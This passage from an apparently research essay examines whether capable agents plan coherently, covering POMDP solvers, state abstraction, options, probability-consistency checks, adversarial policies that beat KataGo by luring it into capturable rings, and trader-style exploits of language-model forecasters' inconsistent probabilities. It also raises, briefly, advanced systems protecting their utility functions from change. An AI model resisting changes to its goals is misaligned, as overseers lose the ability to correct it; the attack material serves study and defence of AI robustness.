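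When a real signal arrives, the program keeps the sample states that produced the same signal in simulation. In the tiger problem, suppose it has 1,000 samples, half with the tiger on the left. If it then hears a growl from the left, about 425 of the "left" samples and 75 of the "right" ones will match, so 85% of the remaining samples have the tiger on the left, the same probability Bayes' rule gives. Because the program never lists all the states, it can play Battleship on a ten-by-ten board, which has about 10^18 states.

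If the samples represent the belief accurately, the averages lead to the best action as the number of simulations grows without limit, but this is not guaranteed in general for any practical number. Suppose a plan produces a reward only after one particular sequence of 50 actions. Random futures will almost never contain that sequence, so the program will probably miss the plan. It may also run out of samples when it receives a very unlikely signal. Dobson and colleagues note that the established planners, including POMCP, lack either a subexponential limit on running time or a guarantee of accuracy.

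Some solvers can bound how far their policy is from optimal. SARSOP, another widely used solver, calculates upper and lower limits on the optimal value as it runs, concentrating on beliefs that a good policy is likely to reach. If the limits are 10 and 9.8, the current policy's value is within 0.2 of the best possible, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the limits will get that close.

### Evidence from games and benchmarks

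Games with hidden information provide the clearest evidence that worst-case theorems do not rule out strong play. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, is much larger, with about 10^535 possible states according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned the game by playing against itself and reached human expert level without searching ahead. By 2025, another program played Stratego at a superhuman level.

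A more recent example is Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarded only for winning. The program then beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

In a fair two-player game, an optimal strategy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. The two humans won 26% and 36% of their games, so, allowing for luck, they played well below the optimal level. It is unknown how close the program is to optimal. Even an optimal player can lose when information is hidden, so the program's 85 losses are not evidence of mistakes. It could also have made mistakes and still won most of these games, and a stronger opponent might win most games against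 it.

Measuring that distance requires calculating how much the best possible opponent could win. Michael Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 for limit hold'em, a smaller version of two-player poker. They found a strategy that loses on average at most about a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand, even to a perfect opponent. This calculation is infeasible for most larger games.

Benchmarks for general AI systems also compare them with people. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out by experiment. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, that model scored 99.9% later in the year. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

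When a system beats people, we still don't know how much better it could be. A task on which people still did better work would be more informative, because the system would then definitely fall short of the best achievable result. But the difficulty of planning might not be the cause. A game has a clear goal and a simulator that lets a program practice millions of times, whereas a research project usually has neither, so a model that did poorly at research might have had too little suitable training.

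High scores also do not show that a planner is consistent. A planner that always comes within ε of the optimum can still choose erratically among options whose values differ by less than ε. Even a theorem like that of Dobson and colleagues would allow this. Nobody knows how large ε is for today's AI systems.

### Where the helpful assumptions fail

Decodability becomes much less useful when the state has many parts, because the rule must get all of them right at once. Suppose the state consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, and the agent has a separate sensor for each that is right 90% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With ρ = 0.005, a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives a memory of over 5,000 steps. That is longer than the whole horizon, so the theorem offers no improvement over remembering everything. A practical planner might still do well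 by concentrating on the few facts that matter for its decision, but ignoring the rest would need a different justification.

Other people's intentions raise a similar problem. A single partner with two possible intentions is manageable even if their behavior doesn't reveal which one they have. If the agent can see everything else, it can guess the intention at random, so ρ is still 1/2. With 20 such people, there are about a million combinations of intentions, so ρ falls to about one in a million.

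The problem is easier if the intentions never change. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies an agent that sees the state but does not know which of several fixed environments it is in. In one example, a deck contains two copies of one card and one of another. The player can draw a card and put it back as often as they like before guessing which card is duplicated. Someone who is 75% sure that it is card 2 becomes 86% sure after drawing card 2, but only 60% sure after drawing card 1. A single draw can increase the player's uncertainty, but draws never increase it on average. The paper uses this property to show that an algorithm can approximate the agent's best chance of success, even when the agent has no deadline. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory if none of the probabilities has a very large denominator.

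A rival has reasons to change its behavior and conceal it, so the agent can't count on informative signals or a fixed environment. It may want a policy that does well even in the worst case. Bovy and colleagues show that this requirement can make an easy problem hard again. If the agent sees a label for the current state and knows what every label means, it faces an ordinary MDP. If it has several possible lists of what the labels mean and wants to do well whichever list is correct, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is also PSPACE-complete if the agent doesn't know how often its sensor reveals the state.

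Long projects combine many hidden facts with late feedback. A research program may take years to show whether its early decisions were right. If each of 30 decisions has a good or bad outcome that stays hidden until the end, a billion states can look the same until then, and ρ is about one in a billion. Both quasipolynomial planners need useful information at every step. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether planning is also easier when the signals are informative only over several steps combined.

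## Whether planning with simplified models keeps choices coherent

An agent can handle a planning problem with many hidden facts by leaving most of them out of its model. Researchers call this simplified model an abstraction. Its effect on coherence depends on whether the agent keeps the same abstraction or makes a new one for each choice.

### Merging states

The office robot described earlier has 400 possible states. While it fetches coffee, it can ignore the mail and the tidiness of the laboratory. That leaves five locations and two yes-or-no facts about coffee, which make 20 states. Each stands for 20 detailed states that the robot treats as the same.

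Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculate how much an agent can lose by merging states when it can see the state. They merge states only if each action is worth nearly the same in all of them, to within ε, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterward. The agent finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the real problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its value falls short of the optimum by at most

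2ε / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, the proof runs as follows:

1. The merged model's estimate of an action's value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.02.
2. The model may overrate one action by 0.02 and underrate another by 0.02, so the action that looks best is at most 0.04 worse than the one that is best.
3. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. With discounting, these mistakes add up to at most 0.04/(1 − 0.95) = 0.8.

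A loss of 0.8 is small compared with 20, the highest value any policy could have. At ε = 0.025 the bound on the loss reaches 20, so it guarantees nothing. For γ = 0.99 the bound stops guaranteeing anything at ε = 0.005, so a more patient agent needs a more detailed model.

An agent can sometimes plan with merged states without losing any reward. In one test problem, the agent earns a reward for reaching the top of a grid with ten rows and four columns. All the squares in a row are worth the same, so the agent does as well with ten merged states as with the original 40. In another problem, where the agent drives a taxi, raising ε to about 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, but beyond that the value fell sharply. Abel and colleagues suggest that merging had removed information the taxi needed to reach its goal, and the taxi earned nothing unless it got there.

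Abel and colleagues solved each problem before deciding which states to merge, so these tests show what merging can achieve but not how to plan with less computation. An agent could instead merge states that have similar rewards and lead to similar places, which it can check without solving the problem, but the guarantee is then much weaker. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, their bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013.

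### Combining actions into routines

An agent can also simplify by planning in longer steps. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a routine with three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. An option for opening a door might start wherever there is a door, control how the agent reaches for the handle and turns it, and end once the door is open.

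Options speed up planning because information about rewards can travel many steps at once. Value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, works backward from the goal, one action per pass. In a four-room building, options for walking to the doorways gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. With single steps alone, only squares within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

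The routines may not fit together well. In another example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. If the agent reconsiders at every step and switches whenever another option looks better, it cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps. Sutton and colleagues prove that such switching never makes the result worse if the agent has the correct values for its options. Switching also takes little extra computation, because the agent already calculated those values when it planned.

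An agent that doesn't reconsider its plans can look inconsistent. It may pass through the same spot twice and turn left the first time and right the second, because it was heading for different landmarks. Someone who recorded only its location and its turns could not explain both turns with a fixed preference, even if its choices among landmarks were consistent.

### Limiting memory

A finite-state controller is a device with a fixed number of internal positions. It picks an action based on its current position and moves to another position when a signal arrives. The five-position counter for the tiger problem is an example.

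A controller that is too small for its task may do better by acting randomly. Suppose a machine has two hidden settings. In one, the agent earns 1 for pushing a lever, and in the other, for pulling it. A correct action switches the setting, and a wrong one does nothing. The agent receives no signals. If it has no memory and always pushes, it succeeds at most once. If it tosses a coin each time, it succeeds half the time on average, for an expected discounted reward of 10 when γ = 0.95. With two memory states, it could alternate between pushing and pulling and earn at least 19.

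The coin-tossing agent, unlike an agent with unlimited memory, needs to randomize, so it acts differently in situations that look identical to it. An observer who inferred a preference from each action would reach contradictory conclusions.

### Compressing history

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, give a general test of whether a summary of the past is good enough for planning. A summary passes, and is called an information state, if it is as good as the full history for predicting the next summary and the expected reward of each action.

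The belief state passes this test, but a simpler summary sometimes does too. For example, a machine's wear may stay hidden until someone pays to inspect it. The machine's condition after its last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. The agent can use these two facts instead of a probability for every possible condition, even without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

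An approximate information state makes small errors in both predictions. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward, and let δ be the largest total error in the probabilities of the next summary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, planning with the summary loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

With both errors at 0.001 and γ = 0.95, this comes to 0.04 + 0.38 = 0.42. The formula also applies when similar states are merged. Subramanian and colleagues note that it is tighter than Abel and colleagues' bound for that case by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here.

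A short summary must exploit some structure in the problem, because rounding beliefs to a grid is not enough. For ten hidden states, keeping the total rounding error below 0.001 takes a grid with about 5 × 10^27 points, and even then the guarantee allows a loss as high as 2.3.

Agents can learn approximate information states from data, for example by training a neural network to reduce both errors. But the guarantee depends on the largest error over all possible histories, while training reduces the average error over the histories the agent has met. Recurrent neural networks, which also compress history, had done well on benchmarks without such a guarantee.

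### The difficulty of finding a good simplification

Choosing the best options for a planning problem can be harder than solving the problem itself. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes, although value iteration without options solves the planning problems themselves in polynomial time.

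A railway illustrates their proof. People in houses 1, 2 and 3 can walk to one station, and people in houses 3, 4 and 5 can walk to another. The goal is two stops from either station, so it is three steps from every house and planning takes three passes. A direct train from a station to the goal would cut this to two passes for the houses that station serves. Planning for every house in two passes with as few direct trains as possible means choosing the fewest stations that together serve all the houses. With many houses and overlapping stations, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

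Even approximating the smallest set of options is hard, and Jinnai and colleagues report that their approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the original problem. The effort could be worthwhile if an agent reused the same options for many tasks, but finding the best set for a range of tasks is also NP-hard.

Finding the best small controller is also hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) prove that it is NP-hard even for an agent that sees and remembers nothing and only chooses how often to take each action. In their proof, the agent names a point in a network at each step and is penalized if that point is the same as the previous one or linked to it. Its best policy is to choose at random from the largest group of points with no links among them, and finding that group is NP-hard. An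 agent that could remember its last choice would avoid the penalty by alternating between two unlinked points.

These are worst-case results, and software can find good small policies for many problems. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) presents a method that combines two programs. One fixes part of a policy, and the other checks whether any way of completing it could perform well enough. If none could, the search discards every completion at once. In tests on a few hundred benchmarks, the method solved many that earlier tools could not. It can also prove that no single policy of a given size would work in every environment in a set.

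An agent therefore can't count on having the best simplified model, but it may not need it. Its coherence depends on how the simplified models it uses fit together.

### A cycle caused by shifting attention

If an agent always plans in one simplified model and solves it exactly, its choices maximize a single utility function with a single set of probabilities. The choices are therefore coherent relative to that model, however crude it is. If the agent simplifies differently for each choice, this coherence is not guaranteed.

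Suppose an agent rates apartments by adding up their scores for size, light and quiet. Apartment A scores (0, 3, 0), B scores (0, 0, 3) and C scores (3, 0, 0). All three have a total of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. But it has time to check only two features per comparison, and the features it checks vary:

| Features checked | Comparison | Apparent scores | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
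| Size and light | A or B | 3 and 0 | A |
| Light and quiet | B or C | 3 and 0 | B |
| Size and quiet | C or A | 3 and 0 | C |

An agent that starts with apartment A will pay to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. At a fee of 1 per exchange, it ends up back in A after paying 3, which is as much as the apartment is worth to it.

The cycle depends on a poor choice of features. A and B differ in light and quiet, and an agent that checked both would see a tie. The same is true of the other pairs. Each comparison in the table leaves out the one feature on which the losing apartment does well. This would be an odd mistake with three features, but when two options differ in hundreds of ways and the agent can consider only a few, it has to leave some out. Someone else may also influence which features it notices, as a seller does by choosing what to show.

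Accurate models limit how much an agent loses per exchange, on average, when it trades in a cycle. Suppose the agent's estimate of the difference in value between two options is never off by more than e. It pays a fee only if the exchange seems worth more than the fee, so the true gain must be greater than the fee minus e. The true gains around a cycle add up to zero, so the average fee must be less than e. In the apartment example, e is 3. For an agent that switches among several merged models, each meeting the condition of Abel and colleagues with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, e is 0.04.

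The average fee per exchange in such a cycle is small, but the cycle can repeat. After a thousand rounds of three exchanges, the fees could approach 120, six times the highest value any policy could have. This would happen only if someone kept making the offers and the agent never noticed the cycle.

Keeping to one model prevents the cycle, but the agent can still make trades that leave it much worse off. An agent that always ignored quiet would trade apartment B for a cent and an apartment that scored zero on everything. Its choices would be consistent with caring only about size and light, but by its real standards it would have given away almost everything it had. Errors look incoherent only when they conflict, which happens when the agent shifts between models, because a fixed model produces the same error every time.

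### How people simplify

People seem to change models from one task to the next. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked 161 participants to steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven movable obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

Ho and colleagues compared the ratings with a theory of which obstacles a planner ought to notice. In the theory, a planner keeps some of the obstacles in its model, works out a route as if the others did not exist, and then follows that route in the real maze. The value of a model is

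the utility of the resulting route − the number of obstacles in the model.

Each step through the maze carries a penalty of 1, so an obstacle is worth adding to the model only if doing so saves more than one step. Participants were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. In other mazes, some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, and the theory also predicted what people would remember about those obstacles.

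Looking at the maze or moving through it could also have affected memory. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the same patterns to people who had no route to plan, and had others follow a trail of markers through the mazes. The theory still helped explain the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers. It also predicted which obstacles people looked at when they had to uncover each one with a computer mouse.

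The theory does not explain how people find a good model. Seven obstacles give 128 possible models, and Ho and colleagues planned a route with each, which takes far more computation than planning once with all the obstacles included. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation. The planner starts imagining what will happen, looks ahead to where the imagined action is going, and adds an object to its model only when this search flags it as relevant. Their program made good predictions while including only a small share of the objects.

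In the theory of Ho and colleagues, the planner's utility function stays the same from one model to the next, and only its picture of cause and effect changes. Its choice of models is therefore coherent in the sense of bounded optimality, even if the plans it makes with different models conflict. The maze experiments measured attention and memory, so they don't show how often people's choices form cycles like the one with the apartments.

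### One model or many

Planning with many small models takes far less computation than planning with a single large one. Suppose an agent has ten kinds of task, each depending on five yes-or-no facts that the other tasks don't involve. Ten separate models would have 32 states each, or 320 in total, while a single model covering all 50 facts would have more than 10^15 states. A capable agent with varied work would therefore have a strong reason to use many models, but it would need some way to keep them consistent.

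The agent could combine two models whenever a choice involves both. Combining two of the models above gives a joint model with 1,024 states, which is still easy to handle. But the number of states multiplies with each model added, so combining all ten brings back the 10^15 states the agent was trying to avoid.

A method that needs less computation is to remember past evaluations. If the agent compares apartments A and B by size and light, it can record scores of 3 for A and 0 for B. When it later considers C by light and quiet, it records a score of 0. From then on it ranks A first and B and C equal, so no one can lead it around the cycle. The agent stores one number per apartment. However, the ranking depends on which comparison came first, and the agent will still overpay to exchange B for A, though only once. The method also works only for options that the agent meets again and recognizes,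 and complicated plans rarely recur exactly.

The agent could also search for cycles in its choices. This is quick when there are few options, as with round trips among 100 cities. But 50 yes-or-no decisions produce more than 10^15 possible plans and about 2 × 10^44 groups of three plans.

The landmark example suggests that corrections that take little computation may remove much of the waste. Reconsidering at each step saved 126 of the 175 steps that the original plan wasted, or 72%, using values the agent already had. Saving the other 49 would have required planning individual movements, which the landmarks were meant to avoid. These figures come from one small problem, and the proportions may differ in others.

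Learned routines can also conflict with an agent's overall goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes how agents can discover such routines, called options, instead of relying on a designer to provide them. One of its design principles gives each option its own objective, such as reaching a certain place, so training shapes the option to achieve something other than the agent's overall reward. For example, a robot's routine for reaching its charger might take it past an urgent delivery. The robot can interrupt the routine to make the delivery only if it compares the routine with its other options while the routine is running.

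A capable agent that saves computation in these ways would probably be most consistent in frequent or high-stakes choices, because comparing its models helps it most there. It would be least consistent where it rarely uses two models together. This resembles Bales's weaker prediction about where the pressure toward coherence is strongest.

### What abstraction does to goals

A program that manages food warehouses might track only the number of crates at each site, so that its model merges fresh crates with spoiled ones. Abel and colleagues give a merged state the weighted average of the rewards of its parts, using any weights that add up to 1. If a fresh crate is worth 1, a spoiled one is worth 0, and the weights are equal, the program values every crate at 0.5 and will trade a fresh crate for a spoiled one plus a cent.

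If its developers then refine the model so that it distinguishes fresh from spoiled food, the program will pay almost 1 to reverse the trade. If the program's goal was always to have edible food, and the crate count was only a rough measure of that, the goal is the same as before and the program now serves it better, although an observer might conclude that the goal had changed. In the frameworks of Abel and colleagues and of Ho and colleagues, the true rewards exist independently of the simplified model, so refining the model leaves the goal unchanged and helps the program serve it better.

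The matter is less clear if the program's only goal is the merged one, so that it values crates for no further reason. Its old utility function then does not determine how it should value fresh and spoiled crates separately. Giving both a value of 0.5 fits all its earlier choices, but so does giving fresh crates 1 and spoiled ones 0, or the reverse. If it values both equally, its behavior stays the same. Otherwise, it starts to seek out one kind and get rid of the other.

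Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their utility functions from change. A system that refines its model of the world would first have to decide which extension of its old function to the new model counts as the same function. Tests run only while the program counted crates would give no evidence about which extension it would choose, even if all its choices in those tests were coherent.

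Training can also remove information that matters later. A summary that passes Subramanian and colleagues' test has to predict rewards and its own next value, but it may omit everything else. If spoilage never affected the reward during training, the program could leave it out of the summary without earning less reward. If the developers later told the program to value fresh food, it could not act on the instruction until it had learned to track which crates were fresh.

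## Whether the remaining inconsistencies can be found and exploited

Unlike the circular taxi ride, many inconsistencies do an agent no harm until someone finds them and makes an offer that exploits them. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky assumes that if people can find an inconsistency, a more capable agent can find and remove it. Whether this is true depends on how much computation the search takes, and on whether it takes everyone the same amount.

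### The difficulty of checking for consistency

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol will each vote yes or no on a proposal, and an agent thinks each pair of them has a 90% chance of voting differently. Any two of these three judgments are compatible, but all three together are not, because there are only two ways to vote and so at least one pair must vote the same way. For each pair, a trader could sell the agent a 90-cent ticket that pays $1 if the two vote differently. The trader would collect $2.70 and pay out at most $2.

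Three voters can cast yes-or-no votes in only eight combinations, but 100 voters can do so in about 10^30. In 1988, George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a set of probability judgments is consistent is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. The problem is just as hard even if the agent is certain about everything. If the agent gives a probability of 100% to every clause of a logical formula, its judgments are consistent exactly when some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true.

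Consistency is also easier to prove than inconsistency. To prove that m judgments are consistent, one can always list at most m + 1 scenarios, with probabilities that produce those judgments. For example, if the agent lowered each of its three judgments to 2/3, three equally likely scenarios would be enough, with a different person outvoted in each. To prove that a set is inconsistent, one has to rule out every such list. Most complexity theorists believe that some inconsistent sets have no short proof of inconsistency. If they are right, a trader could hold tickets that guarantee a profit without being able to confirm it.

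Some inconsistencies may therefore be impossible for anyone to exploit. People can't predict them, as Yudkowsky expected, but this is because nobody can find them, even though the agent may still have them.

An agent can often avoid the problem by forming its judgments in a way that keeps them consistent. For example, it could imagine 1,000 scenarios and assign each statement a probability equal to the share of scenarios in which it is true. At most two of the three voting statements hold in any scenario, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. This method can fail when the agent knows many facts that every scenario must fit, because finding even one such scenario may require solving a hard formula.

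Experience also removes some inconsistencies that no one has noticed. Over many votes, the three statements are true at most two-thirds of the time on average, so an agent that adjusts its probabilities to match the results will lower its estimates of 90%. Hidden inconsistencies should therefore last longest in judgments about one-time events.

### A bet on the factors of a number

Someone who sets a puzzle can know the answer without being able to solve it. Suppose a bettor picks two large primes at random, publishes their product, and offers bets on the last digit of the smaller prime. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the product's last digit doesn't rule out any of these. (If the product ends in 3, the primes end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9, in either order.) An agent that can't factor the product will give each digit a probability of about 25%.

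If the product were 8,633, the agent could quickly find that it equals 89 × 97, so the answer is 9. With primes 1,000 digits long, multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second, but every published method of factoring on an ordinary computer would take impractically long. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

Suppose the digit is 9. The bettor buys a ticket from the agent for 25 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 9, and gains 75 cents. The product has no other prime factors, so the result was mathematically determined before they made the bet, but only the bettor or someone who could factor the number would know this.

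By the strict definition, the agent is incoherent, just as it would be if it were unsure of a distant digit of π. But it is in much the same position as someone betting on a coin that the other person has already tossed and looked at. The coin could have landed the other way, whereas the factors could not have been different, but an agent that can't factor the product can't use this distinction.

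A more useful test is whether someone with no more knowledge or computing power than the agent could be sure of a profit. The agent's four prices of 25 cents add up to $1, so this person could not, and the agent is only ignorant by this test. If the agent charged 20 cents for each ticket, anyone could buy all four for 80 cents and collect $1, so the agent would be incoherent. Logical induction uses a similar test when it limits its traders' computing time.

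The bettor could also make the ignorant agent look inconsistent over time. After buying the ticket for 25 cents, the bettor reveals the two primes. The agent confirms they are right by multiplying them, and will now pay 99 cents to buy the ticket back. It would then have sold low and bought high, although the number it was betting on has not changed. But it never held both opinions at once, which is why Yudkowsky does not treat his own example, about a theorem and a helpful lemma, as a full violation of the laws of probability.

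The factoring bet shows that a more capable agent cannot always find what people can find easily. A person with a laptop can predict exactly which bet the agent will misprice. But the agent can foresee that it will not know the factors of such numbers, and it can treat the offer as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the bettor knows the answer and asks for the winning ticket, and a 50% chance that the bettor picks a digit at random. When the bettor asks for a ticket on 9, the probability of 9 rises from 25% to 62.5%, so the agent should charge at least 62.5 cents. If it is sure that the bettor knows the answer, it should charge at least $1, because the request reveals the digit.

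### Adversaries against Go programs

Attacks on programs that play the board game Go test whether very strong systems have weaknesses that others can find in practice. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's estimates with a search of possible continuations. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

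Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, although its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

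A second adversary, trained against the patched program with 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

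The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July 2026 match in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone head start. He avoided fights and secured territory. Few people in the Go world had expected him to win.

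Wang and colleagues note that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because optimal play in Go is intractable. But intractability does not explain this particular weakness, because novices can easily be taught to defend against the attack (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*).

A coherent agent with mistaken beliefs about ring-shaped groups would also lose, so losing at Go doesn't by itself show incoherence. But someone who knew the attack could profit from KataGo's beliefs. When KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning, a ticket that pays $1 if it loses should cost about a cent by its own estimate, and against the adversary that ticket would nearly always pay. Unlike the factoring bet, this one doesn't require a secret number, and a person with much less computing power than KataGo can see why KataGo will lose.

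### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version. Tseng and colleagues later tested two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

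The table shows how often each version lost to an adversary trained or retrained against it. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organization FAR.AI.

| Version under attack | Defense | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
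| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates don't fall steadily, partly because the adversaries differ in strength and training. Nearly all of these attacks are variations on the ring, with different sizes and different stones inside. Humans find them all about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learns from one does not seem to carry over to the next.

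Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. An adversary exploiting this weakness won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but won less often against deeper search.

### Guaranteed profits from AI forecasters

Language models that forecast events provide a test closer to the coherence arguments, because a trader could bet against the probabilities they output. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measured inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee.

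They treat each forecast as a price in an automated market. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the statement is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The trader's best plan is to move these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the statement is true, the trader loses on the first price and gains on the second, for a total of

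log(0.4495/0.5) + log(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.01.

If the statement is false, the total is the same. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if it guaranteed a profit of at least 0.01. The same gap guarantees a larger profit when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they guarantee a profit of about 0.057.

The models faced ten kinds of check. One compared a model's answers to a question and a reworded version of it, and another tested whether the chance it gave A, multiplied by the chance it gave B if A happened, equaled the chance it gave both. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles, and the models answered each one separately. On the website questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released in 2024, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on rewordings, but only 27% of the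 checks that a statement was no more probable than one it implied. The average guaranteed profit on opposites was 0.07, about what a trader could earn from a model that gave a statement 50% and its opposite 75%.

Some of these failures could be random variation, since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. But consistency was related to accuracy. Across the models that did better than chance, guaranteed profit on the conditional-probability check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of models was small, and part of the relationship may reflect that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

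Finding these inconsistencies takes almost no computation, because each check involves only a few questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried to remove them automatically. Their program asked a model several related questions, calculated the prices to which a trader would move the forecasts, and used those prices as the new forecasts. This made the model more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

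Correcting for even one kind of inconsistency can leave some of it in place. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the second version. Averaging each answer with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two versions, which still disagree. A forecaster could also pass several consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

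### Whether better agents would escape

If the coherence argument is right, exploits will not last, because, as Grace notes, both an agent and its makers have reasons to remove them. KataGo's makers did respond, and stopping any particular adversary took little computation, but finding the next one took much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defense. Someone protecting a system has to run many such searches, while an attacker needs only one to succeed.

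Even so, patching increased the resources an attack required, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. KataGo was also an unusually easy target because it did not learn between games, whereas a person who lost three games to the same trick would probably change their play. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update during an attack but did not test any.

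Another reply is that a stronger agent can decline strange bets. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the situations in which incoherent agents do worse "may not arise", and an agent that chooses its dealings carefully can make them rarer. Refusing works well against the factoring bet, because a stranger who offers bets on the factors of a huge number is obviously suspicious. But KataGo had to make a move, and it did not detect the threat until it was too late. An agent can avoid only the threats it recognizes, and if it refuses every unfamiliar offer, it also misses the good ones.

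The weakness might also be limited to one type of network. The original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against, but both use the same type of network as KataGo. The vision transformer lost in much the same way. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two designs. On 24 games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But this tested only known attacks, and earlier defenses also did well until someone trained a new adversary against them.

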